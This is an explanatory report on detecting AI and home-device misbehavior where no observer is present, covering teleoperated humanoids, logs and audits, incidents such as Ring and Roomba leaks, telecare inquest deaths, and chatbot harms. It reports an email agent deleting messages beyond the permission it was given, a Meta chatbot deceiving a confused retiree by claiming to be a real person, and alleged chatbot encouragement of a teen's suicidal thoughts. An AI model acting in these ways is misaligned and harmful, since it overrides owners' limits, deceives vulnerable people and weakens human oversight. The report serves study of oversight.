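# Overseeing AI behavior in homes and other settings with no observers

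## What does it mean for an AI system to act with no observer?

Household robots, voice assistants, care devices and AI agents on personal computers do much of their work in private settings, which are places or accounts where only the AI system and the people it serves are normally present. Examples include a home, a bedroom in a care home and a personal computer. A resident is anyone who lives in such a setting or regularly uses it, whether or not they own the device. The provider is the company that makes the device or runs the AI service behind it. Misbehavior is any action by the AI system that harms someone, breaks an instruction or rule, or hides what the system did, whatever the cause. Detecting misbehavior in a private setting is largely a problem of evidence, because the people who need to know what happened were usually not there.

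In a hypothetical case, a woman of eighty-six with a failing memory is at home with a humanoid robot that her daughter bought to do the housework. The daughter leaves at one o'clock. When she returns at five, there is broken glass in the kitchen bin and a bruise on her mother's forearm. Her mother says that the robot took hold of her, and a little later says that she slipped. The app on the daughter's phone lists one finished chore, the dishes. The robot may have gripped her mother's arm by mistake, steadied her when she was already falling, or been in another room. Nobody else was there, and the robot carried the only camera in the house.

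The scene is invented, and its robot is slightly more capable than those now on the market. The closest is NEO, a humanoid from the California company 1X. Abdullahi, in *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*, describes help for elderly parents and disabled people as an eventual goal that the company is still refining. The detail about the glass is more realistic. Vargas (July 2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, treats the risk of crushing glassware as the hard part of building such a robot, and judges that even with its new touch-sensitive hands, NEO would still need reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

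### What a home lacks

A hospital ward or a shop has much oversight that nobody designed. Nurses overhear one another. Customers complain, sometimes about how the customer ahead of them was treated. A camera installed to catch thieves also records the staff, and an inspector can visit and ask to see the accident book. Someone who wants to hide a mistake has to get past all of these checks. Any one of them can fail, but they seldom all fail together because they depend on different people with different interests.

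In a home, there are no colleagues or other customers to see what an AI system does, and inspectors do not ordinarily visit. Residents can install cameras, but many would rather not have one in the bedroom, and the best-placed camera is often the robot's own, which the provider designed and may control. Oversight then depends on complaints, which work only if the resident notices something wrong and can get somebody to believe it.

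Human cleaners and carers have always worked in homes with no observer, but robots change the problem in two ways. First, a carer can answer questions, lose a job or face a court, whereas anyone reviewing a robot's actions has only what its maker built it to record. That record could be far more exact than a carer's memory, or it could be a single line in an app. Second, one carer works in a handful of homes, while the same software may run in thousands. If a fault leaves one odd bruise in each of fifty homes, each bruise looks like an accident, and the provider may be the only party able to notice the pattern.

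### Four situations without an observer

Sometimes an AI system acts with nobody present, as when an agent sorts an email account overnight or a robot does the housework while everyone is out. 1X sells NEO partly on this ability. In *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) invite owners to leave a list of chores, set a time and "come back to a cleaner space every day". Some of a robot's actions leave physical traces and others don't. A smashed vase is hard to miss, but filming the letters on a desk leaves the desk as it was. A robot whose job is tidying will also clear away many traces as it works, so the glass in the daughter's bin could be there because the robot was hiding the damage or because it was cleaning up.

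In other cases the affected person is the only one there. A healthy adult can at least serve as a witness, but may have been asleep or looking the other way, and may want compensation. In a dispute, that person's account is weighed against a record that the other side holds.

The problem is worse when the person present cannot judge what is happening or cannot report it, because then nobody observes the misbehavior in any useful sense. This is true of the mother in the example and of a small child with a talking toy. Less obviously, it is also true of a competent adult who asks a private assistant (an AI system that talks with or acts for one person or household) about a drug dose and cannot tell that the answer is wrong.

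Finally, the observer may be attentive and capable but work for the provider, as in teleoperation, where a remote operator controls the robot and sees through its cameras. Even if the operator is conscientious, their employer would bear much of the blame for an injury and may hold the footage. If the robot bruised someone while under remote control, the operator would be both a witness and a suspect.

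All of these situations can occur in one afternoon. The mother naps, and nobody is watching for an hour. An operator connects at two and leaves at half past, when the mother wakes. Anyone reconstructing the day needs to know which situation applied at the minute of the injury.

### Home humanoids in late 2026

Humanoids are in far fewer homes than speakers, vacuums and chatbots, but they deserve attention here because they combine a vacuum's mobility and a speaker's microphones with hands, and because their makers have had to explain in public who controls them. 1X's product page, *NEO*, lists the robot at 5 feet 6 inches and 66 pounds. It can carry 55 pounds and run for four hours on a charge, and it has two fisheye cameras, four microphones and its own mobile data connection. Its body is soft, and covers on the joints keep fingers out. Even so, Merritt (2026) noted in *For $20,000, a humanoid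 robot will do your household chores for you* that it sometimes falls over, which matters more in a house with a frail resident than in a laboratory.

1X opened pre-orders on October 28, 2025, at $20,000 for early delivery or $499 a month for later delivery. Jang and colleagues promised the first deliveries in 2026, mainly in the United States, and deliveries to other markets from 2027. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), a post dated April 30, 2026, reports that the company received 10,000 orders in five days. The post told customers that some would get a robot that year and others later. It also said that the robots then leaving the factory were going first to 1X's own staff for testing in homes. A pre-order only reserves a place on a waitlist, and 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) makes no commitment about when customers will be invited to buy.

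In *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, Koetsier (2026) still called NEO "upcoming" on November 3, 2026, and repeated the chief executive's promise that complete robots would reach homes within the year. Some employees had already taken home NEO heads without bodies. A video from 1X's chief designer shows one of these heads, a factory reject, sitting on a shelf. When someone asks, it picks a film and starts it on the television. Such a head is in effect a smart speaker with very good vision, so there is already little difference between a household robot and a private assistant.

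It is hard to tell how much NEO does alone. Jang and colleagues say it can open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights from the first day. If NEO does not know a chore, the owner can book a 1X employee, whom the company calls an Expert, to guide it using a virtual-reality headset. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* adds that NEO cannot pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things.

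1X has claimed more autonomy for NEO than outsiders have seen. Its press release about its World Model software said that NEO could generate and carry out actions "across countless scenarios". But when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried the robot around its launch, it did none of its tasks autonomously, Merritt reports. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive, told an interviewer that remote operators would do most of the work at first, according to The Jerusalem Post. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports him saying that NEO will eventually handle most tasks itself, though not very well at first. Early owners can therefore expect strangers to operate the robot fairly often.

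1X has promised three main controls over those strangers, and press accounts differ on the details in ways that matter:

- **Consent.** AiNews reports that the owner must agree each time an Expert connects, and that the lights on the robot's ears change color during the session. Ynetnews' *NEO* describes time windows that the owner sets in an app. Under a window that stays open all afternoon, the daughter would have consented without knowing whether anyone came.
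- **Rooms.** Owners can mark no-go zones. The Robot Report describes these as places where the robot will never go. In the account from Ynetnews, the robot may not enter them under remote control, which would leave it free to roll its cameras into the bathroom on its own.
- **Blurring.** The software can blur people in the operator's view. SlashGear mentions faces only, and a blurred face does nothing for a voice or for a bank statement on the table.

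The Shortcut's *Neo 1X is a humanoid robot that'll try to do the housework* reports a further promise that operators cannot open training videos without the owner's consent. All of these are promises a provider makes about its own conduct. 1X's pre-order terms describe the product information on its site as a general illustration and disclaim any warranty that the robot will match it; buyers see the terms of sale only when they purchase. Owners also have a constant incentive to loosen the settings. Road to VR reports that Børnich describes privacy as a sliding scale on which the robot works better the more data its owner gives up. The OECD's *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes* (2025), an AI-written entry in an incident monitor, lists the launch as a hazard because of the cameras, microphones and remote operators, but reports no actual harm.

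These controls set in advance who may look, but they do not show the daughter who has looked. In their launch post, Jang and colleagues do not mention a record of sessions that an owner could open.

Another company, Tau Robotics, already has humanoid robots cleaning the homes of paying customers in San Francisco. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reported in August 2026 that Tau had begun a pilot, open to 1,000 households, in which robots vacuum, wipe counters and take out the trash for $30 an hour. In early December the service was still limited to selected applicants. Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, writes that Tau usually sends two robots to a visit, and that a person at a central location operates each one with help from AI. If the customer goes out, only people working for Tau are watching the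 robots.

Other makers are further behind or working on a small scale. *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes the Nori A3, which sells for $1,688 and whose maker planned a second batch of 100 for the fall. Tesla now aims to deliver its Optimus to customers in late 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Teleoperation may outlast this early period. A commentary in The Robot Report urges 1X to make it a business, with workers miles away running robots in homes, hotels and eldercare facilities.

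### Who was moving the arm

A bruise does not show who caused it. The cause is especially hard to identify with 1X's NEO because several parties can control the same hand. NEO works by itself by default, an Expert can guide it, and 1X advertises that the owner can pilot it "from anywhere in the world" with a phone and a headset.

The AI system itself may be at fault, perhaps because it misjudges where the forearm is or carries out a reasonable instruction badly. The provider may be at fault, either through a careless or malicious operator or through a decision that no one in the house sees, such as a software update that makes the arms move faster. Or an intruder may have got in with a stolen password or through a security flaw. The Jerusalem Post reports that Børnich concedes a breach is always possible, although 1X says it has built in several layers of protection. One man has already gained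 access to thousands of robot vacuums by accident.

The remaining possibility is that another resident steered the robot. A grandson with the app on his phone could do it, and so could a former partner whose login still works. Most of the controls that 1X describes help little here, because they put the owner in charge. The owner may be the wrongdoer, and the person with the bruise may never have had an account.

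Getting the cause wrong can lead to the wrong remedy. A faulty grip calls for a software fix in every home that uses the same software. An abusive operator should be dismissed and perhaps prosecuted, and a break-in calls for new credentials and a security patch. If a relative is using the robot to hurt the mother, replacing the robot does not protect her. Each party can also shift the blame, since a provider can blame an injury on misuse and a relative can blame it on a glitch.

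A robot's action can also have more than one cause. An operator at Tau has help from AI, and a 1X Expert may be supervising the robot's actions more than performing them. If a person chooses which glass to pick up, the software closes the fingers, and the glass breaks, knowing that an operator was connected at the time does not settle whose error broke it.

### Logs and audits

Telling these cases apart requires a log, which is a time-ordered record of what a system sensed, decided and did. A log useful to the daughter might show that the robot started the dishes on its own at 2:04, that an operator connected at 2:31 with approval given from a particular phone, that the left hand closed with unusual force at 2:33, and that the operator left a minute later. An audit is an examination of such a record to establish what happened or whether someone followed the rules. It is more convincing when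 the auditor is independent of whoever produced the log and has other evidence to check the log against, even if that evidence is only a bruise and a bin.

People who rely on a log need to know that it has both integrity and completeness. Integrity means that the entries have not changed since the system wrote them, and completeness means that the system recorded every relevant event. A log can have one without the other. If someone at the provider deletes the 2:33 entry that evening, the log loses its integrity. If the software only ever recorded finished chores, the single line about the dishes is unaltered, so the log has integrity, but it is incomplete because it contains no information about the arm. Completeness also depends on which events count as relevant, and the provider usually decides that long before anyone is hurt.

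A log entry can be unaltered and in its proper place and still be false. If the vision software misidentified the mother's wrist as the handle of a mug, the log will show a mug at 2:33.

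## What has gone wrong with home devices, and how was it found out?

Speakers, cameras and robot vacuums have been in homes long enough to have a public record of failures, and personal software agents have recently added to it. For nine incidents between 2017 and 2026, there is enough evidence to say who was at fault, who exposed the problem and how. Several involve very little AI but are still relevant, because a security camera gives a provider's staff the same view of a bedroom that a robot would. None of the nine involves a humanoid robot.

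### Mistakes by the AI system

In May 2018 a woman in Portland, Oregon, had Amazon's voice-controlled devices in every room to run the heating, lights and security system. The Seattle television station KIRO 7, which identified her only as Danielle, reported that one of her husband's employees phoned from Seattle and told the family to unplug all the devices because he had received audio files of a conversation inside their house. Her husband did not believe him until the employee mentioned that they had been talking about hardwood floors.

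Danielle called Amazon repeatedly. By her account, an engineer told her that the company had checked her logs and found exactly what she described, but he did not say why it had happened or whether anyone else was affected. Pullen (2018), *Amazon Explains Why Woman’s Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded*, reports that Amazon gave a public explanation on May 24, about two weeks after the phone call. Amazon said the speaker had misheard background conversation four times in a row, first as "Alexa", then as a request to send a message, then as a contact's name, and finally as "right" when it asked for confirmation.

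According to Amazon, the speaker played both of its questions out loud, but Danielle said that it gave no audible warning. Only Amazon had the log, which might show whether the speaker played the questions but not whether anyone in the room could hear them. Although Amazon's servers held a record of the whole sequence, the company learned of the problem from a customer, who had heard about it from the man in Seattle. If the recording had gone to a contact who ignored it, probably nobody would have known.

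The next case was also discovered because someone was within earshot. In December 2021 a ten-year-old girl asked her family's Echo speaker for a challenge, and Alexa read out one it had found on the web, telling her to touch a coin to a live plug. Her mother, Kristin Livdahl, heard it and shouted "No, Alexa, no!", according to Mediaite's *Amazon Hastily Reprograms Alexa After Device Tries to Electrocute 10-Year-Old Girl*. Livdahl posted a screenshot on Twitter the day after Christmas. The Western Journal's *Amazon Alexa Dares Girl, 10, to Shock Herself with Electrical Outlet* identifies it as a page from Alexa's voice history, the list of past requests and answers that Amazon keeps for its customers.

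The Daily Beast reported that Amazon contacted Livdahl on Twitter and told the BBC that it would stop the assistant from suggesting the challenge again. Boing Boing's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to electrocute herself* (2021) quotes the company as saying that it acted "as soon as we became aware of this error", which was within about two days of the post. The voice history had contained the dangerous answer from the moment Alexa gave it, so the log was good enough, but someone had to recognize that the answer was dangerous. The first person to do so was a mother who happened to be in the room.

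The third mistake came from OpenClaw, a software agent that lets an AI model act on its owner's computer and accounts. Goldman (2026) reports that Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had tried it on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. When she moved it to her real inbox in February 2026, it began deleting her email, although she had told it to ask before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

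Yue said the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, according to *Incident 1542* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures. Compaction shortens the earlier part of a long conversation to make room for more. If she is right, the rule was no longer in the agent's working copy of the conversation, so the agent did not decide to disobey her.

The public evidence consists largely of Yue's own screenshots. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* describes one in which she accuses the agent of deleting her messages without approval and it replies, "I violated it. You're right to be upset." The reply is weak evidence of what the program did, because a language model will often agree with an accusation whether or not it is true. A list of deleted messages from the email service would be much better evidence. Without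 one, even the extent of the damage is unclear. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the database entry describes an attempt to delete emails.

### Wrongdoing by providers and their workers

Residents had almost no way to discover the next case, because nothing changes in a home when someone at a company watches a recording made there. In May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, charged the camera maker Ring with letting any employee or contractor open customers' private videos. Amazon has owned Ring since February 2018, but the worst of the alleged conduct came earlier. According to the complaint, as quoted by Good Morning America, until July 2017 Ring put no technical or procedural limits on employees' ability to download or save those videos.

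Over about three months, one Ring employee watched thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women. According to the parts of the complaint quoted in ABC30's *Ring security cameras gave every employee 'full access' to all customer video*, he looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom" and often spent an hour or more a day on them. In August 2017 a supervisor noticed that he was watching only videos of "pretty girls", and Ring fired him.

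Ring (2023) replied that it had promptly dealt with these matters on its own, well before the FTC's inquiry, and denied breaking the law. It settled the case, so the allegations did not go to trial. Someone inside Ring did catch the man, but the company's systems had not flagged him, even though he was opening the bedroom cameras of dozens of women he had no reason to watch. The supervisor noticed what kind of videos he chose, a pattern that a more careful employee could have hidden by also watching other footage, such as views of driveways.

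People who did not work for iRobot viewed images taken by its Roomba J7 vacuum. The company had placed development versions in the homes of employees and paid volunteers to gather data (Pringle, 2023). The images went to Scale AI, a company that hires workers to label pictures so that software can learn to recognize objects. In a 2020 project, workers in Venezuela posted at least 15 of the images to social media groups where they talked about their jobs. One image showed a woman on the toilet, and another showed a child.

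Somebody passed screenshots to journalists, who asked iRobot about them in the fall of 2022. Shortly afterward, iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI. The journalists published the story that December, roughly two years after the project. According to MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), iRobot said that each image had a matching consent agreement signed by the employee or paid volunteer testing the vacuum, and that it had notified the people in the 15 images. Nearly a dozen other testers came forward after the first story and said they had received no notice. The agreements they shared covered the use of video for machine learning but did not mention that other people would look at it.

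Fradella, Grispos and Joun (2026) point out in *Your robotic vacuum is a witness* that these pictures leaked through the ordinary process for training the software, without any hacking. The vacuum did what iRobot had built it to do, so even a perfect log of its movements and decisions would have shown a normal cleaning run. To discover the leak from records, someone would have needed a list of everyone who opened the images after they left the house, both at iRobot and at its contractor.

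The FTC announced a second case, against Amazon, on the same day as the one against Ring. It concerned company policy rather than one person's misconduct. The FTC said Amazon indefinitely kept recordings of children talking to Alexa unless a parent asked it to delete them, and even then failed to remove the transcripts from all of its databases. Amazon also kept some location data that users had asked it to delete. It discovered that failure itself but, according to the agency, repeatedly failed to fix it.

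Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, but it disagreed with the FTC's claims and denied violating the law. Parents could ask Amazon to delete data, but they couldn't check the company's databases to see whether it had. A regulator could demand an answer, but it took years for one to do so.

### Intruders and exposed cameras

The FTC alleged in its complaint against Ring that intruders took over the accounts of about 55,000 US customers. The intruders could watch live and stored video, and some used the cameras' speakers to shout racist slurs at children and threaten a family with violence unless it paid a ransom. The FTC also alleged that Ring had ignored warnings from its employees, outside security researchers and the press, and did not add a common protection for customer logins until 2019.

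The agency did not explain in its announcement how each household found out. A family would almost certainly notice a stranger shouting from the camera in a child's bedroom, but was much less likely to notice one who watched silently. Families who were watched silently may have learned about it from the company or not at all.

Something similar happened in May 2024 to owners of Ecovacs robot vacuums. Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, was watching television when his vacuum began making sounds like a broken radio signal. He opened the app and saw that a stranger was using its camera and remote control. According to heise online's *Vulnerability in Evovacs vacuum robots allows remote control by hackers*, he thought it was a glitch, reset his password, restarted the vacuum and sat down again beside his wife and 13-year-old son. The vacuum started up at once, and this time he could clearly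 hear racial slurs.

Intruders took over at least three Ecovacs robot vacuums within a week, in Minnesota, Texas and California, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*. PC Gamer's *Robot vacuum cleaners are being hacked to spy on your family* reports that researchers warned Ecovacs of security problems in December 2023, about five months before the attacks, and that many customers reportedly heard nothing from the company.

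Swenson is the only resident in the nine cases who could see an intrusion on a screen while it was happening, and he still explained it away at first. People expect gadgets to malfunction. An app's notice that someone has connected is useful only if the owner can tell whether the cause is a stranger, a family member or a bug. Gizmodo's *Hacked Robot Vacuums Across the U.S. Started Yelling Slurs* quotes an owner as saying, "It could have been worse." The same access would have let a quieter intruder watch the family for weeks.

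In early 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, bought a DJI Romo vacuum and tried to steer it with a video game controller. He found that the login for his own machine also gave him access to nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how he could see through their cameras, switch on their microphones and draw floor plans of strangers' homes. He took the problem to The Verge, a technology news site, which contacted DJI.

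DJI, however, told Popular Science that an internal review had identified the flaw in late January and that it sent out fixes on February 8 and 10. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* does not date Azdoufal's discovery, so it does not establish who found the flaw first. The first repair may also have been incomplete, since TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* reported at the time that the flaw was not fully fixed. DJI did not address in its statement whether anyone else had used the same access before Azdoufal did.

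### Who brought the incidents to light

The table sorts the nine incidents by the source of the wrongdoing. The last column gives the time from the start of the misbehavior until someone not involved in it noticed or disclosed it.

| Incident | Source of wrongdoing | Who brought it to light | Evidence | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo sends a private conversation, 2018 | AI system | The contact who received it | The audio files, then Amazon's log | Not reported |
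| Alexa suggests touching a coin to a plug, 2021 | AI system | Resident | What she overheard, then the voice history | Immediate |
| OpenClaw agent deletes email, 2026 | AI system | Resident | The agent's activity and chat messages | Noticed while it was happening |
| Ring worker watches women's videos, 2017 | Provider's employee | Another employee | A supervisor's observation | About three months |
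| Roomba test images reach social media, 2020 | Contractor's workers | Journalists | Leaked screenshots | About two years |
| Amazon keeps children's Alexa data, case brought in 2023 | Provider's policy | Regulator, though Amazon found part of it | The company's own data practices | Years |
| DJI Romo cameras open to a stranger, 2026 | Provider's security flaw | An owner, though DJI credits its own review | The access itself | Not reported |
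| Ring accounts taken over, case brought in 2023 | Intruders | Probably residents, where intruders spoke | The intruders' voices | Not reported |
| Ecovacs vacuums taken over, 2024 | Intruders | Resident | Noises and the live view in the app | Noticed while it was happening |

Residents found four of the nine problems, if the Ring takeovers count as one of theirs. A family's contact, an employee, journalists, a regulator and an owner experimenting with his own vacuum found the others. Security researchers were not the main source for any of the nine, although they warned about Ecovacs before the takeovers. No provider has an undisputed case of catching a problem through its own monitoring. The closest are DJI's claim about its internal review and Amazon's discovery that it was failing to delete location data, which the FTC says did not lead to a lasting fix.

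How long it took to discover a problem depended heavily on who was at fault. When the AI system or an intruder did something that people in the room could see or hear, they usually knew within minutes. When the provider or its contractors were at fault, discovery took months or years in the cases where the time is known, and no resident found out by noticing something odd at home. Azdoufal is a partial exception because he was an owner who found a provider's mistake, but he did so by looking at the provider's system from the outside, which most owners could not do.

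No incident in the table began with another resident, but residents do misuse these devices. Fradella and colleagues describe a husband in Taiwan who filmed his wife through their vacuum's camera. The case came out because he used the recording in court. Abuse inside a household may be the kind least likely to reach a newspaper, because the person who controls the account also controls the evidence.

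Nine cases are too few for meaningful percentages. They also range in size from one frightened child to 55,000 accounts, which a count of cases doesn't show.

### What the known incidents leave out

A more serious problem is that the table can't include incidents nobody discovered, and these probably differ from the ones it does include. Suppose that intruders get into 100 home cameras. Ten of them shout at the family and 90 only watch. Residents notice nine of the ten loud intruders but only one of the 90 silent ones. The public then hears of ten intrusions, nine of them loud, and could reasonably conclude that most camera intruders shout, even though 90 percent of them were silent.

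No one knows what share of problems with home devices goes undetected, but the Ring case comes close to proving that some do. According to the FTC, after Ring caught one employee and restricted access to customers' videos, it could not determine how many other employees had watched them improperly, because it had not taken basic steps to monitor who opened which videos. The number could be zero or large, and no investigation can now recover it because the necessary records never existed.

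The other cases are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. After interviewing data labelers and researchers who study the trade, MIT Technology Review concluded that the 15 Roomba images were unlikely to be the only ones that had leaked. It knew about those 15 only because someone had shared the screenshots. In the coin case, a child whose parents were in another room might have ignored the suggestion, and the answer would then have remained unread in the voice history.

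A failure is also more likely to become public if people will listen to the person who discovers it. Yue works on AI safety at one of the world's largest technology companies, Swenson is a lawyer, and Azdoufal could understand what he was seeing and had a news site willing to call DJI. An owner without these advantages whose agent deletes a few hundred messages may blame themselves or write to customer support, and neither leaves a public record. The mother with the failing memory is even less likely to make a failure public. The table includes no care devices, toys or companion chatbots, whose users are often the least able to complain.

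Public catalogs have the same gaps and add a delay. The AI Incident Database created its entry on Yue's agent on June 18, 2026, almost four months after her post, although major news outlets had covered the story within a day. A count of agent incidents made in May from the database alone would have missed one of the best known.

The record is also biased in the other direction, because a company that quickly catches a prying employee, or closes a security hole before anyone uses it, has little reason to announce it. Providers therefore probably catch problems more often than their near-absence from the table's third column suggests. DJI may be telling the truth about its review, but outsiders cannot distinguish a provider that quietly finds most of its problems from one that finds hardly any, because neither reports them publicly.

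For these reasons, the table is a poor guide to how common each kind of misbehavior is, and it doesn't show that residents are good at detecting problems. It is better evidence about how problems can be detected. Each row shows how someone found out, and several of these discoveries depended on luck that a provider could replace with a procedure. Ring, for example, could have checked a random sample of employees' viewing sessions every week instead of waiting for a supervisor to become suspicious. Such a sample would catch quiet misconduct as readily as the obvious kind. It would also have let Ring estimate how many other employees were doing the same thing, provided that the company had recorded the sessions.

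### No reported injuries from humanoids at home

As of early December 2026, news searches found no reports of a humanoid robot injuring someone in a household accident, or of 1X's NEO causing damage or injury in customers' homes. The searches did not cover lawsuits or NEO deliveries late in the year, and they did not include Tau Robotics by name, though its humanoids already clean customers' homes. They could easily have missed a minor accident reported only in a customer's post.

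Humanoid robots have had little time to cause accidents in homes. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, wrote in July that NEO was due in American homes only at the end of the year. With so few humanoids in homes, one would expect no reported injuries even if the robots were fairly dangerous.

The closest case the searches found happened in public, when a humanoid robot kicked a small child during a demonstration in June 2026. According to Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, the engineers said the robot had worked "as intended", but witnesses remembered it differently. Someone filmed the incident, so people who were not there could judge for themselves. Ulanoff (2026), in *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it*, saw the video and called the kick accidental, but thought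 it was time to reconsider bringing such early robots into homes. He also wrote that the kick hit the child's chest, not the stomach, as in Prada's headline.

If the same kick had happened in a living room, the only footage might have come from the robot's own cameras, which may not have been pointing at its foot. In that case, anyone investigating would have had to weigh the engineers' statement against a small child's account.

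## How do harms come to light when the person affected cannot report them?

Most of the residents who exposed failures of speakers, vacuums and agents could describe what they had seen, and other people believed them. Small children and people with dementia often cannot give such an account, and a person in a mental-health crisis may trust the system that is harming them. If the person has died, someone else has to work out what happened from a physical trace or a stored record.

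For older people living alone, the most detailed evidence comes from inquests into deaths involving telecare, which connects a resident to a call center through a pendant, wristband or pull cord. Telecare relies on simple devices and human operators rather than AI, but care robots and automatic fall detectors are meant to do the same job.

### Alarms that brought no help

In England and Wales, a coroner who learns of a continuing danger to life must report it to whoever has the power to act, as Julian explains in *Reducing risks of further deaths*. One such report concerns Anoush Summers, a frail woman of 77 who lived alone in London and was visited by carers twice a day. Buckett (2024), in *Anoush Summers*, found that someone reported on January 6, 2024, that her wrist alarm was broken, and that nobody repaired or replaced it. She fell at home some time after 4:45 p.m. on January 11. A carer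 found her at nine the next morning, still wearing the alarm, and she died of hypothermia two days later. The coroner concluded that the lack of a working alarm had probably contributed to her death.

The fault was in her care notes, but the last carer to see her had not read them. Nobody had told the carers how much of the notes to read or trained them to test an alarm. Their employer, Supreme Care Services (2024), wrote in its reply to the coroner that a replacement normally took five working days. January 6 was a Saturday, so by that standard the new alarm was not yet late when she fell. The company learned only after the inquest that urgent replacements had a two-day standard.

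An alarm can also work and still not bring help. In *Mr YZ*, Godfrey (2025) describes a 64-year-old man whose Huntington's disease slurred his speech, altered his response to pain and reduced his insight. At 2:20 one morning in March 2024, he used the emergency cord in his sheltered accommodation. He had an open ankle fracture and was bleeding heavily. His first words were unintelligible, but when the operator asked questions, he indicated that he was fine. The operator logged an accidental call, and the man died before eight that morning.

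The log entry was false because the operator relied on the account of a man who could not judge his own condition. Godfrey found that the operator had followed the industry's guidelines, and warned that callers with dementia could face the same risk. Appello, which ran the service, changed its call protocols after the death.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Caroline and Bernard Cleall Prevention of Future Deaths Report* (2025) describes a couple whose telecare operator sent the service's own responders to the house. The responders called the fire brigade only after they arrived and found the fire. The fire service wants telecare to include, by default, a smoke detector that alerts the operator without anyone pressing a button. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reginald Cauthery Prevention of future deaths report* (2022) describes a man whose telecare nobody reviewed, even though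 agencies knew that his fire risk was rising and his mobility was getting worse. The coroner noted that a frail person's smoke alarm often helps only if somebody else recognizes the sound and calls for help.

Sometimes the person affected does report the problem, and it makes no difference. Eileen Pollard, who died of a heart attack, had complained many times that her call bell was out of reach or not working, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Report to Prevent Future Deaths*.

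### Why an omission is harder to notice

A harmful action often leaves evidence such as a bruise, broken glass or footage, but a device's failure to act may leave none. On a day when nobody needs help, a broken alarm looks the same as a working one. If a resident presses her alarm pendant only about twice a year, a fault can stay hidden for months, whereas a carer who tests the pendant every Monday would find the fault within a week.

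Automatic detectors spare residents from having to press a button for help, but they can make failures less visible. A resident who presses a pendant alarm that isn't working may realize that nobody has answered. Suppose a fall detector in a care home raises 40 alarms in a month, 10 of them for real falls, and misses five other falls. Staff who check every alarm can count the 30 false ones from the log, but the log has no record of the five missed falls. Staff will discover a missed fall if the person is still on the floor when somebody walks in, but a resident with dementia who gets up again may never mention it.

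The manufacturer of such a detector would hear far more about false alarms than about missed falls, and could easily respond by making the detector less sensitive. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* that staff may disable a system whose alerts disrupt their work. They also point out that care homes usually have staff on site who make scheduled rounds, whereas private homes often have long gaps between visits. Staff on a round have a chance to find a fall the device missed, but in a private home the next chance may be the following morning's visit, as it was for Summers.

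There is little evidence about care robots themselves. Yap (2026), in *Experts warn of new risks as humanoid robots enter personal spaces*, reports only a forecast that lifelike robots could leave children and older people more exposed to misinformation, privacy risks and emotional attachment. Still, the telecare deaths suggest what to look for. A care robot could have a known fault that nobody fixes, or it could accept "I'm fine" from a confused person on the floor and record that all was well.

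### Conversations that relatives read too late

When a private assistant harms someone through what it says, the evidence is usually better because the stored conversation contains most of what the system did. But relatives may have no reason to read it until something terrible has happened.

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef, had suffered a stroke and was having bouts of confusion. On March 25, 2025, he packed a bag to visit a friend in New York, where his wife Linda believed he no longer knew anyone. Linda suspected a scam and hid his phone, Horwitz (2025) reports in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*. Their son called the police, who said they could not stop Wongbandue but persuaded him to carry a tracking tag. He left that evening, fell near a parking lot on the way to the train, and died three days later.

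The family searched his phone the day after the fall. They found nothing in his calls and texts, then opened Facebook Messenger and found "Big sis Billie", a chatbot that Meta itself had created. It had sent him flirtatious messages, insisted that it was real and given him a street address and a door code.

All his conversations with the chatbot came to about a thousand words, perhaps five minutes' reading, and they were on the phone that Linda had hidden. She had been worried about a human robber. Even a quick look might not have shown her that he was talking to a chatbot, because its first few messages had pushed the AI warning off the screen, and its profile had a blue check mark above the letters "AI" in small type. When Linda saw the messages, she asked who the woman was, and her daughter had to explain that it was a chatbot.

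Meta declined to comment on Wongbandue's death or on why its chatbots could claim to be people. When Reuters published the story in August 2025, Meta's rules still allowed romantic roleplay with adults. A Reuters reporter had found the same chatbot still proposing dates four months after the death. A search found no later lawsuit by the family.

After Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, his father searched Adam's phone for an explanation. He expected to find it in texts or social media, but found months of conversations with ChatGPT. Adam's parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Edelson PC (2026), the law firm representing them, they allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. If so, the chatbot also made it less likely that anyone would notice in time.

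OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. In its court answer, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it. OpenAI bases its denial on what it calls a "full reading" of the chats. The two sides therefore disagree largely about what one record means. Both could be describing it accurately, since a long conversation can contain a hundred suggestions to get help and also passages that undermine them, and an excerpt could support either side.

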